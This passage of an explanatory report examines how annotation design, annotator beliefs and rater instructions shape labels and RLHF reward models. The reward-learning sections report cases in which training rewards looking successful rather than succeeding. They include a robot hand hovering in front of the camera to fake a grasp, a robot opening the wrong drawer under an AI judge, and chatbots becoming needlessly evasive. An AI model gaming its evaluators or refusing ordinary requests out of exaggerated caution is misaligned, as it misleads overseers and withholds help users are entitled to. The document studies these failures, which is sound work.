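| E | Offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all of them | 59.0% | 31.8% |

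Different people worked on each version, so chance alone would produce some difference. Suppose individual annotators' rates of answering "hate speech" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Two random groups of 183 people using the same version would then typically differ by about 15 × √(2/183) ≈ 1.6 points. The 6.7-point gap between A and D is far larger. The 1.4-point gap between B and C could easily be chance under this assumption, although Kern and colleagues report it as statistically significant.

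In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) re-analysed these answers and found that AI models' labels varied even more when the task changed. For the human annotators, the total variance in the share of positive labels was 13 to 15 times the variance from sampling 3,000 tweets alone. A margin of error based only on the number of tweets would therefore be almost four times too narrow.

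### Why one screen produced fewer labels

Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The two percentages add up to about 78 positive labels per 100 judgements in A and 87 to 91 in the other versions. Annotators may have clicked one button and moved on, even when both labels applied. Kern and colleagues also suggest that seeing the two labels together made people think harder about the difference between them.

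The definitions could have contributed to this. Read literally, the definition of offensive language excludes hate speech, but annotators were also told in the tutorial that a tweet could be both, and were given an example. The contradiction is easier to notice when both labels are on the same screen. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations and said they should have included a sixth version with the buttons in a different order.

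In an earlier experiment by four of the same researchers, annotators labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen, but only 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on question order, when the questions were on separate screens. Separate screens raised the figure in the later experiment, which makes the effect of a single screen harder to predict. In both experiments, asking about hate speech first produced more hate speech labels.

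Fatigue may also have affected the answers. In versions D and E, people went through all their tweets once and then saw them again for the other question. Each question got fewer positive answers when it came second than when it came first. People may have become bored or careless, but they had also just made 50 judgements on the other question, which could have changed their standards. The researchers did not test for fatigue separately.

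### What the models learned

The team then trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on each version's answers to 2,250 of the tweets. They kept all three answers per tweet instead of taking a majority vote, and repeated the training ten times to average out chance differences. They tested the models on all five versions' answers to the other 750 tweets.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one.

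| Training version | Offensive: balanced accuracy | Offensive: AUC | Hate speech: balanced accuracy | Hate speech: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.2% | 0.846 | 69.0% | 0.806 |
| B | 79.2% | 0.866 | 70.4% | 0.803 |
| C | 80.2% | 0.862 | 68.1% | 0.800 |
| D | 79.7% | 0.857 | 70.1% | 0.801 |
| E | 79.4% | 0.863 | 69.6% | 0.794 |

None of the models could come close to 100% accuracy, because people often disagreed about a tweet and a model makes only one prediction for it. For offensive language, the model trained on version A was the least accurate, including on version A's own test answers. Its predictions also differed noticeably from those of the other four models, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between 0.68 and 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among those four. For hate speech, version A's model had the highest AUC but only the fourth-best balanced accuracy.

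Eckman and colleagues now tell survey researchers that changing only the questionnaire can raise accuracy by two percentage points, and they call version A "not ideal". The original paper concluded, more cautiously, that none of the five versions was clearly the best.

The models' scores depended more on which version of the questionnaire supplied the test answers than on which supplied the training answers, so some versions seem to have produced answers that were easier to predict. The models did not do best on test answers from the version they were trained on, as they should have if each had learned the particular habits of that version's annotators.

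These measures could have missed a real effect, however. If version D raised the share of people calling a tweet hate speech from 30% to 37%, a model trained on those answers should ideally give it a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.30. The model would still classify the tweet as not hate speech, and if other tweets shifted in the same way, their ranking would not change either. Comparing the models' probabilities with the share of positive answers in each version would be a more sensitive test.

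BERT is also far smaller than today's chat models. The experiment is strong evidence that the arrangement of questions changes people's answers. It is weaker evidence of how much this affects a model, and it can't show how much it would affect a current one.

The study also did not test the effect of wording, because every version used the same definitions and label names. The versions differed only in order and layout.

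### "Offensive to you" or "offensive to anyone"

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did compare two wordings. They asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a tweet was offensive "to you" and whether it could be offensive "to anyone". For tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, workers answered yes to the first question 26.9% of the time and to the second 42.5% of the time. This gap is more than twice the largest gap between Kern and colleagues' versions. But unlike "forbid" and "not allow", the two questions mean different things, so different answers to them can both be right. A developer who labels either set of answers simply "offensive" hides that difference.

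The study was mainly about the dialect. Perspective, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at less than 10%. Speakers of the dialect consider both sentences harmless.

Sap and colleagues examined two large sets of labelled tweets, including the collection that Kern and colleagues later drew on. They used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In both sets, annotators had applied labels such as "offensive" or "abusive" more often to tweets that looked like African American English.

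A classifier trained on the first set exaggerated the pattern. Among tweets that annotators had not considered offensive or hateful, it mislabelled as offensive 46% of those in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, it gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for the others. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

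The annotators may not have caused all of this. The tweets in the first set came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, which includes words with harmless everyday meanings, such as "bird", so the search may have collected unusually coarse tweets in one dialect. Sap and colleagues also had to assume that people are equally toxic in both dialects, because nobody had checked the 56 million tweets.

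Three groups of workers gave new labels to 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet thought 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. That share was 33.1% among workers who were also shown the dialect and 30.1% among those shown the race.

This shows that annotators' answers depend on what they know about the speaker. It doesn't prove that the extra information alone made them more accurate, because the instructions also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them. The examples for the third group included tweets by Black authors already marked "not toxic". Some annotators may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or tried not to seem prejudiced.

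### Annotators' beliefs

A later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and to answer questions about their own politics and beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black without swear words or slurs, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English, and five contained ordinary swearing.

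People who agreed more with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in their agreement account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. People who thought hate speech does more harm rated the same posts as more racist (0.53), while conservatives rated them as less racist (−0.44).

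Beliefs mattered much less for the other posts. The correlation between the racial-beliefs scale and racism ratings of the posts in African American English was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts. People with more traditional values found the swearing somewhat more offensive (a correlation of 0.25).

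Averages over five posts are steadier than single ratings, so these correlations overstate how well beliefs predict a single label. The researchers therefore ran a second study closer to ordinary labelling, with 571 posts and six ratings for each. Higher scores on the racial-beliefs scale again went with lower racism ratings for anti-Black posts, but political leaning no longer had a significant effect on those ratings. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

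Sap and colleagues also compared the second study's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated slightly more with the ratings of people high on the racial-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

### The person or the text?

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) compared the influence of annotators' traits with that of text features in four existing datasets of harmful language. Its statistical model gave every annotator and every text its own baseline. Without these baselines, 50 ratings from one unusually strict annotator can be mistaken for 50 separate pieces of evidence about people of the same age or gender. The method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so only the clearer ones remain.

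In the two datasets analysed whole, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. Features of the text, such as the number of hateful or negative words, accounted for 5 of the 7 remaining effects in one dataset and 11 of the 15 in the other. The rest were combinations. For example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In one dataset, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger ones, while among liberals it was the other way round, so averaging each age group's ratings would have hidden the difference.

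For a third dataset, Maurer and colleagues split 4,309 annotators into two similar groups of equal size and analysed each separately. About half of the effects appeared in both groups. One was the value that people place on protecting the vulnerable, the only trait that had an effect by itself in both groups. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator minded seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Those questions are so close to the rating itself that the answers explain little about why people differ.

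So people's beliefs about the subject seem to predict their answers better than broad categories such as gender or race do, though how much those beliefs matter depends a lot on the text. This fits the earlier finding that beliefs about race mattered for anti-Black posts but hardly at all for posts in African American English.

### Error to remove or information to keep

The traditional view is that a post either meets the definition of hate speech or does not, and that disagreement is error. Developers who hold this view write clearer instructions and take a majority vote. The best evidence for this view is that answers vary for reasons unrelated to the post, such as the layout of the screen, and that kind of variation is not worth keeping. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they scored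 the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators appeared to judge posts full of slang and misspellings less harshly, but traced this to a coincidence in which annotators received which posts.

Others argue that disagreement often reflects real differences between people. Eckman and colleagues advise developers to treat it as "signal", and Sap and colleagues consider a majority vote inadequate for toxicity. The best evidence for this view is that people's answers differ in predictable ways. For instance, one analysis by Maurer and colleagues suggests that women rate posts containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do.

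A majority vote can erase such a difference. Suppose a post insults a group that makes up 10% of annotators, and 90% of that group call it hateful, but only 20% of everyone else does. The overall share is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%, and a majority of three random annotators will call it hateful only 18% of the time. A soft label of 27% keeps the minority's votes, but it does not record that nearly everyone in the targeted group found the post hateful.

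Much of the dispute depends on what the developer wants to know. "Do you find this offensive?" is about the annotator's own reaction, so two people can disagree without either being wrong. "Does this break our rule against insulting ethnic groups?" is more likely to have one right answer, although people may still read the rule differently. Keeping every answer also keeps the ratings of people who see little racism in anti-Black posts because they resent minorities, so a platform would still have to decide whether to give those ratings the same weight as everyone else's.

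How much annotators disagree can also depend on how they are prompted. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 annotators who were prompted to draw on their own life experience with 44 who were not. The prompted group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78), and its answers to the same item varied more. Part of the extra variation could be due to the prompted group being larger, since smaller groups tend to show less of the variety in people's views.

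Researchers can help separate lasting differences from accidents by asking new people and seeing which patterns return. Maurer and colleagues did this by splitting their annotators, but a real but weak effect can disappear when the sample is halved. The method also requires many more annotators per item than the usual three. With three random annotators per post, 73% of posts get no annotator from a group that makes up 10% of the population.

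## Judging the behaviour of robots and vehicles from short clips

The models in the cases so far mostly learned to predict people's answers. People's answers can also be used to reward a system for behaviour they prefer, which is useful when that behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to define. Most people can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but a programmer writing a reward for it has to describe the backflip using heights, speeds and angles.

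### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games using preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two outputs is better. This is an early form of what developers now call RLHF. It works as a cycle:

1. An agent, the program that controls the robot, starts by moving at random.
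2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or answer "can't tell".
3. A reward model learns to score each moment so that the clips people preferred get higher totals.
4. The agent practises and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores from the reward model.
5. The person compares clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle continues.

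The backflip took about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. In that time the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Nobody could have judged all of that practice in an hour, so the reward model scored it instead. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, but thought the backflip it produced was less elegant.

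Contractors made most of the comparisons for the standard tasks, taking three to five seconds on each. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true score in eight simulated robot tasks. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors' answers worked better than those of a simulated annotator that always chose the clip with the higher true score. The contractors had instructions to prefer robots that were standing upright, which apparently gave the agent a more useful intermediate goal.

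The fifth step matters because a reward model's scores are unreliable for behaviour that is missing from its training data. In one test, the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies went on endlessly.

### Turning choices into scores

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

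P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's total scores for the two clips. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If 80 of 100 people prefer clip A, the best fit sets P to 0.8, just as a classifier does best by predicting the share of people who say yes. The odds are then 0.8/0.2 = 4, so r_A exceeds r_B by ln 4, or about 1.39.

The gap is 1.39 regardless of why the 80 people preferred clip A. They may have thought the robot moved more safely in it, or the clip may only have looked better from that camera angle.

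The gap also depends on assumptions about the annotators. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Then 0.8 = 0.05 + 0.9P, so P is 0.83 and the gap rises to ln 5, or about 1.61.

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to rank six robot-control models from more than 8,500 comparisons of robot videos. People answered more accurately when they had to write down a reason, although the ranking used only their choices.

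*RoboArena* (2025), from a separate project, notes that the formula assumes identical conditions for every comparison. Suppose 80% of people prefer robot A on a moderately hard task, but opinion is evenly split on a task so easy that both robots succeed. If half the comparisons come from each task, A wins 65% of them, and the gap between the robots' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62 although neither robot has changed.

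### The hand in front of the camera

One of OpenAI's robots was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

A single camera produces a flat picture, in which a hand closed around a ball can look much like a hand hovering in front of one. An annotator choosing the clip closer to the goal can judge only from that picture. Annotators share this error, so adding more of them would not have helped. Comparing new clips, which prevented the endless rallies in Pong, would not have helped either, because the new clips had the same ambiguity. The comparisons therefore did not train the reward model to score a real grasp higher than a fake one.

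OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Its account gives no figures for how often the problem occurred or how much the lines helped.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of problem mathematically. They assumed that people see only part of what happens, form a belief about the rest and choose the clip that seems better. Standard RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to people on average, even if other behaviour is better.

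This example of the robot hand uses invented numbers. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When people see the hand over the object, they are 90% sure that it is a grasp. A robot that tries to grasp succeeds 70% of the time, and people can see when it fails. Trying to grasp therefore looks worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on average, while hovering looks worth 0.9 every time, so training favours hovering even though it is worth 0. If better depth cues cut people's confidence that the hovering hand is grasping to 10% and change nothing else, hovering looks worth only 0.1 and training favours trying to grasp.

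Lang and colleagues also proved that when this training falls short of the best possible behaviour, the system either makes its performance look better than it is, as the robot hand did, or wastes effort to make a good impression. The same problem can arise with language models, whose answers may convince people without being right.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge videos of robots. These models make mistakes too. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding an object above a towel instead of placing it there, and two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

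In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such mistakes can affect training. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, but the drawer above it was already partly open. They trained some copies of the robot's control program on scores from Robometer, an AI judge of camera images, and others on the simulator's record of whether the robot had done the task.

| | Right drawer opened | Task failed, wrong drawer opened |
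|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on the AI judge | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on the simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement. The judge's overall accuracy was also misleading. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but in most failures the robot had made little progress, which made them easy to recognise. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the judge scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores better than the outcomes it replaces, so the robot now succeeded in many cases where it had previously made little progress, and opened the wrong drawer in many others.

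The effect carried over to a real robot. In 120 trials for each type of training, it opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time after training on the judge, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record and 8.3% before either.

The wrong drawer, unlike the hovering hand, was visible in the pictures, but the fix was similar in that it changed what the judge saw. Luo and colleagues redrew each video with the other objects back in their starting positions, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

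### What makes a path better?

Even if a clip shows everything important, "better" can mean different things. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Nothing bad has happened in the first clip, but the second shows better driving.

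Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up the rewards within each clip, so it assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total. The researchers likewise told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and to consider only events they had witnessed. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, which describes the same method, words the question as which clip "best shows steps towards fulfilling the desired goal". That wording encourages people to consider where the behaviour is leading. Knox and colleagues found that in a simple driving game, the quality of the decisions predicted people's choices better than the rewards within the clip did.

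Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a game of this kind to test whether the wording of the question affects people's choices. A delivery vehicle moves around a grid. An ordinary move costs 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the game. Suppose that the vehicle starts five moves from its destination and makes three moves:

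| | Path A: away from the destination, to a coin | Path B: straight towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | −2 − 7 + 50 = 41 | −3 − 1 + 50 = 46 |

For "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", the better answer is path A, which has the higher score so far. For "Which path reflects better decision-making?", it is path B, which can still reach the higher final score. If the question is "Which path do you prefer?", people have to decide for themselves what matters.

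If people answer a different question from the one the formula assumes, the learned reward can be wrong even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that 80% of people choose B because it reflects better decisions, while the formula assumes that they compared the scores so far. The formula then puts B's score 1.39 points above A's. Both paths have three ordinary moves, and A also has a coin. A reward model that scores only roads and objects, fitted to this pair, would therefore value a coin at −1.39 points instead of +1.

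### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught online participants the rules and let them play the game. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the three questions and asked them to judge 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers had chosen the two new wordings by proposing several and voting on them.

Only nine people per question remained in the analysis. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, and could not find a tenth suitable person for the question about decision-making.

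People asked which path they preferred chose the one that had scored higher so far 54.8% of the time. Asking about immediate outcomes instead raised this to 65.2%, a statistically significant increase. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect, as people chose the path with the better decisions 68.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% when asked which path they preferred. People asked for their preference already tended to judge by the quality of the decisions, so there was less room for change.

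Even the significant result is uncertain. The test treated the answers as independent, although each person gave about 50. If individuals' rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, two random groups of nine would typically differ by 15 × √(2/9) ≈ 7 points even if both were asked the same question. The observed difference was 10.4 points.

The researchers also used the answers to learn reward functions, the rules that assign points to what happens in the game. They checked how often the best driving under each learned reward function was near-optimal under the real one, meaning its score was at least 90% of the way from that of random driving to the best possible. Both new questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. This is encouraging, but the wording does not easily explain the improvement for the question about decision-making, because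 people's choices had barely changed. The researchers repeated the test on ten random divisions of the same answers, which cannot show whether new participants would produce the same result.

A second version of the game added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random other tunnel, so a good decision could have an unlucky result. With ten people per question, neither new wording significantly affected the judgements it was meant to influence. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck, but it significantly shifted their answers towards the quality of the decisions. That question still improved the learned reward functions, while the question about decision-making helped only when there were many answers to learn from.

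### Teaching people how to judge

In other experiments, the researchers taught participants to calculate either the score so far or the best possible final score. Participants practised on sample pairs and learned whether each answer was correct. This table shows how often people chose the path favoured by each measure, before the arrow for the comparison group and after it for the group that the researchers tried to influence:

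| What the researchers changed | Higher score so far | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Relevant scores shown on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

Training had a larger effect than wording alone, especially for the score so far. But the trained groups also got a more explicit question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of the question. Showing the scores on screen worked for both measures, but developers normally cannot do this, because the true scores are what they are trying to learn.

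The researchers suspect that learning to work out the best final score and then learning a second game tired people out. Those participants reported more difficulty concentrating than the ones who had learned to use the score so far.

More consistent answers did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge paths by the score so far did so well, but the reward functions learned from their answers often led to poor driving. Most pairs compared two paths of three moves each. Adding 2 points to the reward for every move would raise both totals by 6 and leave the gap unchanged, so those answers could not show whether each move loses 1 point or gains 1. If each move gained a point, the vehicle would score highest by driving around forever and never making its delivery. Results improved when the researchers added 50 computer-generated comparisons in which one path reached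 the destination early, so the choice of clips was at least part of the problem.

People also did not fully agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on the score so far rated their agreement at 4.2 on average, and those trained on the best final score rated theirs at 6.3. Training can make people's answers fit the formula, but those answers may reflect the rule more than what people want from the vehicle.

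### Scoring paths for self-driving cars

Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, asks raters a more detailed question about real traffic. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters score three possible five-second paths for a car in a rare situation, such as an animal on the road. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more if several problems occur together.

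These criteria leave less doubt about what "better" means. Raters also see a map, the camera images and what the other road users did next, which is more information than a two-second clip gives them. But if they know that nobody got in the way, they may judge a risky path too favourably.

For a new path, software calculates a score from the ratings of nearby paths. One team used this score as a training reward for a driving model called Poutine, which scored 7.99. A similar model, AutoVLA, scored 7.56 after training that rewarded it for staying close to the path the car actually drove. The two models also learned from different data. The comparison favours Poutine because its reward was the same score used to rank the models.

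The lowest possible score is 4, even if the raters gave the nearest path only 2 points. A path that closely follows one they considered dangerous can therefore get the same score as a path unlike any they judged. Training on the score in this form would not penalise the dangerous path more than the unfamiliar one.

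## Instructions to the people who rated chatbot answers

Annotators judging a robot clip usually look for one visible goal. A chatbot gets requests for poems, medical advice, computer code and sometimes help with a crime, and its reply can be pleasant but false, or true but dangerous. Developers therefore have to decide how much to tell annotators about what makes one reply better than another. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each decided differently in 2022, and all three then used RLHF to train models on the annotators' answers.

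### OpenAI's two orders of priority

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors judged its replies. The researchers chose contractors partly by how often their judgements matched the researchers' own, aiming for at least 75% agreement.

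A contractor scored each reply from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all four to nine replies to the same request. Ranking saves time because nine replies produce 36 comparisons (9 × 8 / 2), but one person's reading of the instructions affects all 36. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

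The contractors looked for replies that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", aims that can conflict. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that training the model to refuse harmful requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

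The instructions for the final tests allowed contractors to prefer a reply that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful, except in high-stakes areas such as medicine and law. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two people choosing at random would agree on half of all comparisons, so this is about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed slightly more often (77.3%).

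Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures measure the effect of the whole training process and don't show how much the instructions contributed, because the researchers did not train a second model on labels collected under different instructions.

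Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions made InstructGPT hedge too much. Its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed began with a statement that the result was impossible to predict accurately. The researchers had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, and they think the contractors rewarded hedging as a result. InstructGPT also followed most harmful requests. This is consistent with the decision to put helpfulness first during training, but that link is also an inference.

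### Anthropic's undefined words

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave annotators at Anthropic much more freedom. Annotators talked with a model and, at each turn, picked the "more helpful and honest" of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let annotators "interpret these concepts as they see fit", but did tell them that "lying isn't helpful".

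They selected annotators mainly for holding varied and sophisticated conversations, because they thought such people would also judge replies well. They did not select for agreement, and when they compared some of the annotators' choices with their own, the choices matched only about 63% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among contractors who had passed a test of how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers.

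*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls Anthropic's approach descriptive because it leaves room for many people's ideas of "helpful". A prescriptive approach gives annotators one detailed definition to apply. Google took this approach for its LaMDA chatbot, deriving its definition of "safety" from its own AI principles. Descriptive instructions suit developers who want to capture a range of beliefs and prescriptive ones suit those who want to encode a single belief, but some disagreement remains with either.

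Some of Anthropic's models became evasive, often responding to mildly sensitive questions with exaggerated caution, such as by recommending professional help to anyone who expressed unhappiness. Bai and colleagues observed this behaviour but inferred its cause. They reasoned that a flat refusal is an easy way to be harmless, and that the conversations rarely contained an excellent answer to a harmful request because annotators in the provocation task picked the worse reply. Training another model on choices of the less harmful reply could have tested this explanation. The wording "more helpful and honest" may also have had an effect, since the researchers think their advice about lying somewhat improved the models' honesty.

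### DeepMind's separate rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind divided good behaviour into rules for its chatbot Sparrow. One rule was "Do not make assumptions about the user", and others forbade threats and financial advice. Annotators received a single rule and were told that Sparrow sometimes broke it. They tried to get Sparrow to break it again in a reasonable conversation, then reported whether they had succeeded.

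Annotators also chose the reply they preferred, after considering whether the conversation called for outside knowledge. If a reply came with evidence, they first judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. This gave them a reason to read the evidence before the reply's style could sway them.

People who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, compared with about three times as often for the model that DeepMind started from. As with InstructGPT, this comparison measures the effect of all the training, and the questions about rules were only one part of it. The clearer benefit of asking which rule a reply broke is that developers learn what was wrong with it. If annotators only say that they prefer reply A to reply B, a developer cannot tell whether B was rude, false or too long.

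### What companies disclose now

Companies have since become less open about this work. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. All the companies aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely explained which takes priority when these conflict. The documents mostly describe the form of the task, such as comparing two replies. They contain little about how the companies chose and trained annotators, and the recent ones often omit the collection of human feedback. Companies also increasingly use AI-generated judgements, so a missing description could mean secrecy or less human labelling.

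The most detailed public evidence is several years old. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still relies on papers from 2019 to 2022 for examples of how OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind instructed annotators. Coyne also finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none.

### One greeting, three ratings

Even perfect instructions would not help if people had no settled opinion to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100.

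The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called the two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and the threshold for a match was 0.9 for PRISM but 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

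Those totals include ratings that should differ. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same prompt and the same reply, and only 44 of these also involved the same model. The PluriHarms researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs of prompts. In one of these four, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16.

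Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to report | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
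| Measurement artefact: confusion or careless reading | 4 | A "reply" that merely repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their answers months earlier. A constructed preference contains more information than a non-attitude. Someone might rate the Kanye West answer 87 when thinking about balance and 54 when thinking about evasiveness, and both concerns may be real.

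The sorting depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk under "non-attitude", largely because they could not imagine such a preference. But PRISM users often saw several replies side by side, so a greeting might have scored 10 next to a livelier reply and 100 next to a dull one. The researchers also sorted only inconsistent cases, so the results can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

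### Two ways to ask about a reactor

PluriHarms treated three pairs of prompts as equivalent requests in different words. The two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of 281 pairs of ratings, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

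A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one pair, the first prompt asked which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and the second asked where its current chief executive went to college. In another, both prompts asked about finding weaknesses in an app, but only one included the words "without exploiting them". Because no prompt was repeated, the 16.7% combines any effect of wording with the ordinary variation in a person's ratings. An additional survey gave 15 people two pairs of reworded prompts, including the pair about the app again. Two of the 15 (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points.

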